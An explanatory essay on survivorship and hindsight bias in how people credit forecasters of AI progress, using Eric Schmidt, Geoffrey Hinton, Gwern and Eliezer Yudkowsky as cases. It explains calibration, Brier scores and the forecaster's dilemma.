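# Survivorship bias in crediting people who predicted AI progress

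## How correct AI predictions are remembered and wrong ones forgotten

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a filter while ignoring the rest. When people judge who understands where artificial intelligence is heading, the filter is memory. They remember a prediction that came true, praise the person who made it, and treat that person as a guide to what comes next. They forget the same person's wrong predictions, along with the people who made only wrong ones. Below, a hit is a prediction that came true on its stated terms and by its stated date, and a miss is one that did not.

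### One speech by Eric Schmidt

On 10 April 2025 Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, spoke at the AI + Biotechnology Summit in Washington. He said the industry believed that within one year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers", as quoted in SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. He also expected AI "graduate-level mathematicians that are at the top of graduate math programs" within the same year, according to India Business & Trade's *AI’s rapid rise could replace programmers by next year*.

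Eighteen months later, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) credited Schmidt as one of the few people who had predicted what AI would do in mathematics, and noted that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd dates the forecast to July 2025, so he does not mean the April speech. He probably means a podcast episode that Moonshots (2025) recorded on 5 June and published on 17 July. In it, Schmidt said that world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge "in the next one year", and world-class AI programmers "within the next one or two years".

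Schmidt's mathematics forecast did well. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in discrete geometry, in May 2026, just within the forecast's one-year window. According to Todd, by October AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward) and hundreds of other open problems. There is no agreed test for a "world-class mathematician", but it is hard to find a definition by which Schmidt was badly wrong.

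The April claim about programmers had a deadline of April 2026, and it was wrong. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, put the number of US software developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, more than 400,000 above the level when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. CompTIA's *New tech job postings hit three-year high* reported that employers added 260,000 workers in technology occupations in April 2026, though that monthly series is volatile and includes tech support and cybersecurity as well as software. Indeed Hiring Lab also found that software job postings had risen almost 15% since February 2025, while postings of all kinds had fallen 7%.

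Narrower groups offer Schmidt's defenders better evidence. The blogger seldo reports in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen 19% from its late-2022 peak. The official US category "computer programmer", which covers people who write code to someone else's specification, shrank 16% between May 2024 and May 2025. Both declines are serious, but nearly all of the second came before the speech, and neither group is close to being the vast majority of programmers.

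Schmidt quickly retreated from his forecast about programmers. In the podcast, recorded eight weeks after the speech, he said that programmers "don't go away at the moment" and that only the junior ones do. By the following March, according to LatestLY's *Eric Schmidt on AI Coding*, he was saying that the best engineers direct AI systems instead of writing code, and will become ten times more valuable. He has also doubted AI too much. Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*, reports that he told a security conference he "was proven completely wrong" about AI, which he had doubted while running Google. A reader who knows only his mathematics forecast would not know about the retreat or the earlier mistake.

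### The filters a prediction passes through

People can be praised years later for a prediction only if they made it in public, others kept a record of it and quoted it, and they still have an audience.

Selection begins with who makes predictions. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI progress, argued in an older analysis that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and even more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In one collection of public statements, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Of the 41 statements in the collection made since 2000, 29 came from AGI researchers or other AI researchers, and only six came from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts granted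 that the optimists might have expected human-level AI sooner because they knew more. It also concluded that published dates would tend to be decades too early, but most researchers' dates for progress in mathematics have since turned out to be far too late. The evidence that enthusiasts make most of the predictions is therefore much stronger than the inference that their dates are too early.

Doubters who think human-level AI is far off have little reason to name a year for it, and a claim like "overhyped" can't be proved wrong on a particular date. This is an inference from their incentives, not from a count of predictions. Marcus's "pure fantasy" could be checked only because Schmidt had already given a date. Doubters who never dispute someone else's dated prediction have no record of being right or wrong.

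Private agreement with a prediction may leave no record. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that AI would soon outperform radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody pushed back. A video records what Hinton said, but not what the other two thought. Gans found the argument compelling at the time, and years later worried that he and his co-authors had repeated it in their book *Prediction Machines*. In fact, the book listed five jobs in medical imaging that people would go on doing. The book's more careful view is in print, but Gans's agreement with Hinton is known only because he volunteered it.

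People quote predictions after the outcome is known, and they choose the ones that match it. In a speech in April 2025, Schmidt put superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, six years away. In the podcast he said "within 10 years". These statements are compatible, but his admirers will quote the speech if superintelligence arrives in 2031 and the podcast if it arrives in 2034. Someone who talks about the future often enough will have a quotable prediction for many different outcomes. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) reports another of his predictions, also unresolved, that there will be specialised AI savants in every field within five years.

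Finally, the audience affects whose predictions are remembered. Schmidt's standing comes from Google and his fortune, so he still gets invitations after a failed prediction about programmers. An unknown blogger who made the same two predictions in April 2025 would also have been right once and wrong once, but would probably not have been mentioned in October 2026. The hosts of *Moonshots* introduced Schmidt as having more actionable information than almost anyone, and the same episode carries an advertisement for a newsletter that promises trends "10 years before anyone else". Programmes that sell foresight have a reason to book guests who are remembered for a correct prediction and will give a bold date for a new one.

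### Hindsight bias and generous scoring

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as having been more predictable than it was. For example, the reasons for AI's success in mathematics now look plain, and Schmidt gave some of them in the podcast: mathematics has a smaller language than ordinary speech, and a system can practise it endlessly without data from the real world. Yet in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Anyone who says in late 2026 that AI was obviously going to succeed early in mathematics, but did not say so in 2024, is showing hindsight bias.

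Survivorship bias comes from an incomplete sample of predictions. Someone who remembered perfectly how uncertain things looked in 2024 would still be misled if they saw Schmidt's forecast about mathematics but never heard the one about programmers. Survivorship bias inflates the credit for correct predictions by hiding the wrong ones, whereas hindsight bias can reduce that credit by making the correct predictions look easy.

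Vague predictions can be counted as correct if their terms are read generously afterwards. In early 2025 seldo predicted that AI would create "many, many more programmers". By mid-2026 junior hiring had collapsed, total developer employment had grown modestly, and large numbers of marketers, teachers and analysts were building software with AI tools without calling themselves programmers. Seldo's verdict was "right about the developers, wrong about the title". That may be fair, but a reader in 2025 would have taken "programmers" to mean people with programming jobs. If the word can also mean a marketing manager who has built a dashboard, it is hard to see what would have counted as a miss. To seldo's credit, the post states the original prediction next to the verdict, so readers can score it more strictly.

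### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton has a reputation for foresight because he bet on neural networks decades before they succeeded. He began working in the 1970s on these programs, which are made of simple connected units that learn from examples, and continued through long stretches when most AI researchers considered them a dead end. In 2012, a network he built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of the field then took up deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Hinton shared the Turing Award for 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He was right about something important when most of his colleagues were wrong, but his bet did not specify when neural networks would succeed.

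Hinton's prediction about radiology did include a time frame. *Is the Singularity Near*, from MRI Questions, has the fullest wording. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists now and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years."

Training programmes expanded instead. US radiology residency positions rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to a Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number of practising radiologists grew from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, barely keeping pace with the population. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate of about 10% growth over the past ten years. It also reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025 and some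 4,333 open posts in March 2026, which took 130 days each to fill.

These figures refute the advice more directly than the forecast. Gans argues that Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI can read scans, but not how many radiologists a country should train. Reading scans takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and health insurers and regulators have a say in who may do it. Even for image reading alone, the forecast was wrong at five years. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, reports that most radiology models still look for a single finding in a single type of image. In May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of what he probably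 meant, but it drops the deadline from his original claim.

Hinton's prediction was wrong, but a doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like it.

### Memory keeps the spectacular misses too

Some wrong predictions are remembered because they make good anecdotes, especially when an eminent person was confidently wrong. Journalists return every year or so to Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would outperform radiologists. *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives no other example, and calculates that even the ten-year version of this one would come due in November 2026.

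The classic case is Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Histories of AI have quoted the line ever since, usually as a warning against optimism. Simon's contemporaries who wrongly expected very little from computers are seldom quoted as a warning against pessimism. The researchers who answered the 2024 survey won't be either, even though their median date for a major mathematical result was some 28 years too late, because a survey median isn't tied to a named person or a quotable sentence.

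A list of famous failures is therefore also a filtered sample. The *Geoffrey Hinton* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, gives the predicted arrival as 2021 and leaves out "It might be ten years". The prediction did fail, but the omission makes the failure look more clear-cut than it was, just as admirers omit caveats from successful predictions. Because the archive includes only failures, readers cannot use it to work out how often AI predictions come true, and a list of only successes has the same limitation.

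### Scoring a full record

Judging how good a forecaster is requires a full record of every checkable prediction the person made in a stated period, selected by a rule that does not depend on how the predictions turned out. It also helps to know the base rate, which is how often predictions of that kind come true across the whole group. A forecaster who gets 60% right has done well if the base rate is 20%, but badly if it is 90%.

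Forecasts stated as probabilities can be judged by two further measures. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

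Suppose Anna and Ben judge the same ten claims about AI. Anna gives each claim a 90% chance of coming true, and Ben gives each 30%. Three of the claims come true.

- Anna pays 0.01 for each of the three that happened and 0.81 for each of the seven that did not. Her average is (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.57.
- Ben pays 0.49 for each of the three and 0.09 for each of the seven. His average is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

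Ben is perfectly calibrated, although he had no idea which three claims would come true. Anna did much worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. But if we count only the three claims that came true, which are the ones people will talk about later, Anna scores 0.01 and Ben 0.49, so Anna looks like a far better forecaster.

The same sums show that exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this measure. If Ben believes 30% but announces 90% to sound bold, he should expect a score of 0.57 instead of 0.21. Statisticians call a measure a proper scoring rule if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe.

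Schmidt and Hinton gave no probabilities for the predictions described here, so calculating a Brier score for either would require guessing what their words meant. If "completely obvious" means 95%, Hinton's five-year claim receives a penalty of 0.90. Todd published a 7% probability that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind by December 2027, which receives a penalty of 0.86.

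## When a correct prediction is evidence of skill

Few of the people credited with foreseeing AI progress have had their full record of predictions scored, and most readers know them for one bold prediction that came true. That prediction is still evidence of skill, but the evidence is weaker the more easily someone without skill could have made the same correct prediction.

### One hit among 1,000 commentators

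Suppose that 1,000 commentators each make one bold call about AI. Twenty are skilled and have a 50% chance of being right. The other 980 are guessing and have a 5% chance. On average, 10 skilled commentators and 49 guessers succeed. A correct call therefore raises the probability that a commentator is skilled from 2% to 17% (10/59), but about five out of six of those who succeed are guessers.

Suppose the 59 each make another bold call, on an unrelated question. On average, five of the skilled commentators and 2.45 of the guessers are right again, so someone with two hits is skilled with probability 5/7.45, or 67%. A third hit raises this to 95%. A miss is weaker evidence against skill than a hit is for it, because skilled commentators also miss half their bold calls. One hit and one miss leave the probability at 10%.

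Even if nobody has any skill, somebody will almost certainly be right. Among 1,000 independent guessers, about 50 would succeed once, and there is a 92% chance that at least one would succeed twice in a row. The existence of a commentator who predicted the last two surprises is therefore almost no evidence that anyone can predict surprises. A hit is still evidence about the person who made it. If some commentators are skilled, each of them is ten times as likely to score a hit as a guesser is, so a hit raises the probability that a particular person is skilled from 2% to 17%. It is a mistake to treat the hit as proof of skill, as admirers do, or to ignore it, as debunkers do.

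These figures assume we know how many calls each person made. Someone who makes twenty bold calls by guesswork has a 64% chance of getting at least one right. If all 1,000 commentators made twenty calls, and we heard only that one of them had been right at least once, the probability that this person was skilled would be 3%.

### Several hits from one belief

The rise from 17% to 67% depends on the second question being unrelated to the first, but many predictions about AI are closely related. Someone who believed early in scaling, improving AI systems by training larger models on more data with more computing power, might have predicted on that basis that AI would pass professional exams, write software and win mathematics medals. All three happened, but someone who believed in scaling by luck would have got all three right too.

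In the example, suppose that the second prediction follows from the same belief as the first, so that if the first comes true, the second has a 90% chance of coming true, whoever made it. Nine of the 10 skilled commentators and 44 of the 49 guessers then have two hits. The probability of skill is still 17%, and ten more hits of the same kind would not change it.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how one lucky guess can distort tests of AI forecasting programs. If the presidential election looks like a toss-up in 2023, a careful forecaster answering a long list of questions about US politics in 2025 will hedge, while a gambler will pick a winner and answer every question as though that candidate had already won. The gambler fails completely half the time but gives excellent answers the other half, and so has a much better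 chance of topping the rankings than the careful forecaster. The winning list may contain dozens of correct answers that all depend on the same guess.

Real predictions usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Believing in scaling was not enough to predict which abilities would come first, or when, so a person who also got the order and the dates right deserves more credit than one who said only that models would keep improving. Each correct prediction based on the belief in scaling is also evidence for that belief, but other people can then apply it without consulting the person who held it first.

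### How judging only surprises rewards exaggeration

People tend to ask who predicted an event only after it has happened and surprised them. In a country that has a financial crisis one year in ten, suppose one forecaster predicts a crisis every year with certainty, while another gives it a 10% chance every year. Over ten years with one crisis, the first has a Brier score of 0.90 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. If we score only the year of the crisis, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.81.

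The Brier score is a proper scoring rule only if it covers all the cases. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and announces q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by honestly announcing p. If we discard every case in which the event did not happen, the only penalty left is (1 − q)², and the best announcement is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes.

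Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes how nobody notices a public doomsayer's prediction of a crisis while the economy does well, but the same prediction brings television interviews and book sales if the crisis comes.

Contests with a single prize also reward exaggeration, even when they count every question. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first will win only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports a figure above 90% instead, she will win if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, said afterwards that he had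 modelled what his competitors would submit as well as who would win the games. Fame for correctly predicting AI progress is a similar prize, because it goes to a few people who stood out rather than to everyone in proportion to their accuracy.

### Denrell and Fang on correct extreme predictions

The business-school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters.

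Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who trust their intuition or overreact to a signal predict extreme outcomes more often, and so they correctly predict more of them.

A small change to the example of the 1,000 commentators produces the same result. Suppose all 980 guessers make a bold call, but only one of the 20 skilled commentators thinks the evidence justifies one. On average, the guessers score 49 hits and the skilled commentator scores half a hit, so a successful caller is skilled with probability 1%, which is lower than the original 2%. Only one of the 981 people who made a bold call was skilled, so making the call lowers the probability of skill from 2% to 0.1%, and being right raises it only to 1%. With these success rates, a correct bold call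 is evidence against skill whenever skilled people make bold calls less than a tenth as often as guessers do.

The laboratory results fitted the model. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell (2013) reported that people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes.

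The Wall Street Journal regularly asks about 50 economists to forecast inflation, interest rates and other figures. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* describes how Denrell and Fang studied the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005, counting an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record on extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The analyst with the largest number and highest proportion of accurate extreme forecasts also "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". According to Denrell, this analyst made six such forecasts, but missed by 41.5% on average across all forecasts, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

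Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the outcome in the final period, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods. Sohn had correctly predicted high inflation, and credited the prediction to a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans.

The survey covers only three years, and the pattern across the whole group is better evidence than one analyst's six extreme hits. Average error may also be the wrong measure for some purposes. If failing to prepare for a crisis does far more harm than a false alarm, a forecaster who is usually too gloomy could still be worth listening to.

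Denrell also said in the interview that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That conflicts with the 67% in the original example, which depends on 20 of the 1,000 commentators being skilled. If fewer than 10 were skilled, Denrell would be right.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names the problem a skilled forecaster faces when the public examines forecasts only after extreme events. Honest forecasts will then often look worse than exaggerated ones. The consequences can go beyond reputation. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Higher courts later cleared the scientists.

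To show how the dilemma arises, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and luck, with luck accounting for two-thirds of the variance. They compared three forecasts by mean absolute error, the average size of the error. The "perfect" forecast was exactly the predictable part. The "extremist" forecast always added 2.5 to the predictable part, a very large bias because the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. The third forecast was always 0, the average outcome.

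| Forecast | Error on all outcomes | Error on the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecast was by far the least accurate overall, but the most accurate on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, of which about 0.7 was predictable and the rest was good luck. On these cases the perfect forecast was therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist forecast, at about 3.2, was about 1.1 too high.

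The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. Tichy's example is supermarket sales. If we pick out the items that sold nothing on a given day, every one will have had too high a forecast, because nobody forecasts negative sales, so we learn nothing about the quality of the forecasts. A fair check is to take all the items with a forecast of about ten sales and see whether they sold ten on average. For AI predictions, this means collecting everything a person called 90% likely and counting how much of it came true. If the person gave no probabilities, we can at least do the same with every claim that something would happen "within a year".

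People who care mainly about extreme events can still evaluate forecasts of them. Lerch and colleagues also tested scores that include every case but assess only the probabilities a forecaster gave to extreme outcomes. Under one such score, where lower is better, the perfect forecast got 0.018 and the extremist one 0.575.

### How far this applies to AI

The dilemma depends on how much luck affects the outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcomes large enough, the perfect forecast beat the extremist one on the extreme cases too. If luck accounted for only a tenth of the variance, for example, the perfect forecast would average 0.2 too low on the highest 5% of outcomes, while the extremist forecast would average 2.3 too high. Denrell makes a similar distinction between trading, where results vary a great deal for reasons other than skill, and the Olympic 100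 metres, which no unskilled outsider will win.

On some questions about AI, success may be evidence of skill, as it is in the 100 metres. If capabilities improve along a steady trend while most experts expect a slowdown, someone who simply extends the trend will look bold and be right year after year. That person is reading the evidence correctly, while most experts are underreacting to it. This is a serious objection to applying Denrell and Fang's result to AI, especially as forecasters who expected fast progress were often more accurate in 2025 and 2026.

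When a trend is steady, correct predictions about it are not independent. Five correct yearly forecasts in a row may come from one belief that happened to stay true for five years. They are stronger evidence of skill than one correct forecast, because the trend could have broken in any of those years, but much weaker evidence than five correct forecasts on unrelated questions. They also give little reason to think the forecaster would notice in time if the trend were about to end.

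How people use AI is probably harder to predict than what AI can do, because use also depends on employers, regulators and customers. Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Schmidt's about programmers both faced this difficulty. A good record of predicting capabilities is therefore weaker evidence that someone can predict effects on jobs than that they can predict further capabilities.

### What makes a hit count for more

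Five features make a hit stronger evidence of skill.

- It had a date. Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, argues that people can often foresee where a technology will end up but not when, and that famous successes overshadow many predecessors who had the same idea at the wrong time. A prediction without a date may just repeat the easier half of the problem. If timing is as much a matter of luck as Gwern suggests, though, one well-timed hit doesn't prove much either. The main value of a date is that it allows the prediction to fail.

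- It had a low prior probability, meaning that it looked unlikely beforehand. If the guessers in the original example were right 25% of the time instead of 5%, a hit would raise the probability of skill only from 2% to 4%. If they were right 1% of the time, it would rise to about 50%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a related idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes: a test of a hypothesis is severe if the hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if false. Estimates of how unlikely something looked should come from forecasts recorded at the time, because hindsight bias distorts later ones.

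- It had few rivals. If only three people tried and all were guessing, there would be a 14% chance that at least one succeeded, whereas with 1,000 guessers a success is practically certain. This matters most when we don't know whether anyone in the field has skill. Rival explanations matter as well. If several theories led to the same prediction, its success gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

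- The forecaster stated a mechanism. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that a correct prediction carries weight when there were independent grounds for it, and that for a mere guess, coming before the evidence adds nothing. FT Alphaville defends the economist Nouriel Roubini in this way: his 2006 warning about the US housing market explained how a collapse could spread through the financial system, and would have been useful even if he had been wrong about how severe the recession would be. The reasoning has to stand up by itself, however. Sohn had a mechanism too, and it was expensive jeans.

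- The forecaster repeated the success on new questions. Roubini didn't always manage this. In March 2009, according to the economics site Econlib, he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115. The philosopher Patrick Maher gives an extreme example of success. If someone correctly predicts 99 coin tosses in advance, we should trust their prediction for the hundredth, because it is far more likely that they have a reliable method than that they made 99 lucky guesses. Someone who recites the 99 results afterwards has earned no such trust. Even repeated success needs some care, though. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that in a simple model where performance is skill plus luck, the average skill of those who survive repeated selection can rise at first and then fall.

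## What full track records show about credited AI predictors

### Rebuilding a record after the fact

Few people keep score of their own predictions, so someone else usually has to reconstruct the record years later. The scorer chooses a person by a rule that ignores how the predictions turned out, then collects every testable claim the person made. Before looking up the outcomes, the scorer decides what will count as a correct prediction and how to handle unclear cases. Publishing each verdict lets others dispute it.

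Scoring a track record involves judgement at every step. A forecast of cheap, fast and reliable machine translation could count as one prediction or three, and the choice changes the hit rate. Old claims often lack a deadline or a definition, so the scorer has to supply one while already knowing what happened.

The grading of borderline predictions can change a track record's overall score substantially. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and each edition grades the previous one's. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit and 67% if they count as full hits. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades many people's forecasts for that year, includes a typical borderline case. One forecaster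 expected a model as good as OpenAI's o3 to fit on modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. A Chinese model reached that level in the fourth quarter, so the review graded the forecast "False, but close".

Vague predictions need a different check. Gary Marcus said all seven of his predictions about 2024 were right, including "modest lasting corporate adoption" of AI. A critic he had asked to review them suggested writing down the opposite of each prediction and asking which version fit the year better. If both fit about equally well, the prediction was too vague to earn credit.

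### The dispute over futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people are hopeless at predicting technology decades ahead. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate predictions. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to do the scoring. Arb ignored their fiction and gathered 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction, in which it found hundreds of predictions. It rated the difficulty of each from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

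On predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's correct predictions but not by most of Heinlein's, some of which ruled out things like time travel. Heinlein also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that medicine would have conquered it. Karnofsky judged the overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless.

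The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion after starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Five of the eight people he covered had made too few checkable predictions to score as a percentage. The other three did badly, and Luu then added some better predictors for comparison.

| Predictor | How chosen | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | Famous for fiction | About 50% |
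| Arthur C. Clarke | Famous for fiction | About 50% |
| Robert Heinlein | Famous for fiction | About 35% |
| Patrick Dixon | Wikipedia's list | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Wikipedia's list | 3% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | From Luu's memory | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | From Luu's memory | 100% |

Kurzweil's 7% is far below the 86% his admirers credit him with. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, and cited a Wikipedia list of them. Luu recovered the list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and graded it again. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave Kurzweil scores between these two figures. They found roughly half of his 1999 predictions about 2009 right and more than half of those about 2019 wrong.

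Differences in scoring probably explain most of the disagreement about Kurzweil. Leniency about dates explains little of it, since Diamandis's figure would still be 78% without the 12 near misses. Most of the gap must come from what each scorer accepted as a prediction and as its fulfilment. It is harder to say how much scoring explains the gap between the futurists and the novelists, because Arb and Luu scored different people from different kinds of text. Luu also wanted to know whose methods to copy, whereas Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and a hit rate of 35% to 50% on hard questions is enough to show that it isn't.

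Luu found that futurists who applied one or two big ideas to every subject did badly "whether or not their favored big ideas were correct". People who knew a field deeply and learned from their errors did better. Both findings are plausible, but the evidence for the second is weak because, as Luu acknowledges, the accurate predictors were chosen from memory, and people who were right are more likely to be remembered. Caplan's perfect record shows another limit of hit rates, because he earned it mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

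### Gwern Branwen and scaling

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen responded with an essay on what he called the scaling hypothesis. He argued that the gains from size showed no sign of running out, and that simple neural networks would keep gaining abilities as developers gave them more data and computing power, perhaps until they reached human-level intelligence. He also complained that most of the field, including Google's two big AI laboratories, had not grasped this.

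The essay has held up very well. In November 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Gwern under the title "How an Anonymous Researcher Predicted AI's Trajectory". But its central claim had no deadline, and scoring it depends on what counts as scaling. Larger models brought large gains, but so did new kinds of training, such as rewarding models for solving problems step by step. Gwern was also describing a bet that OpenAI's researchers had already made with their own money and careers, so he shares the credit with them.

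By Gwern's account, DeepMind bet that general intelligence would depend more on finding the right algorithms, piece by piece, than on size. DeepMind later built giant language models too, which suggests that Gwern was closer to right. But its more specialised approach produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Marcus argued more strongly against scaling, writing in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

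Gwern has left unusually good material for compiling a full track record, which one essay can't provide. In "Predicting Google Closures" (2013) he analysed about 350 Google products and gave probabilities that particular ones would shut down by March 2018. Other pages collect predictions about a work of Harry Potter fan fiction and a series of Japanese animated films. He also recorded many forecasts on PredictionBook, a public website for tracking predictions. Most of these have nothing to do with AI, which makes them more useful for judging him as a forecaster, since another success for large language models would mostly test the belief in scaling again.

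### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could kill everyone. By 2022 he considered this almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

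Two of Garfinkel's examples are clear misses. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He warned that this second forecast was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology case especially relevant because it resembled Yudkowsky's later claim about AI, that an emerging technology would almost certainly bring doom soon.

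Critics objected that Garfinkel had picked the examples for being bad. He had said so himself, under a heading that called them "cherry-picked", and had added that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He argued that selective criticism is fair when someone already has many admirers and often points to his own successes. One critic replied that he could write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in the effective altruism movement. The same critic noted that Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. A failed prediction still belongs in a track record after its author disowns it, though disowning it may show that the author has learned something.

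How much the selection matters depends on the claim. Two clear misses are enough to show that a predictor's record is mixed, but showing that it is no better than anyone else's requires collecting other people's misses in the same way.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in reply to Garfinkel, writing that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most of Yudkowsky's peers have no embarrassing predictions because they never made big claims, and that scoring people by their misses rewards those who say little. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and still taking the worldview behind his numbers seriously, since few people have produced a coherent one.

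Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but answered that whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. Someone deciding what to do needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%, and an original thinker can still get that wrong. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, showed how much can depend on the number. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of futures if the likelihood is 50%.

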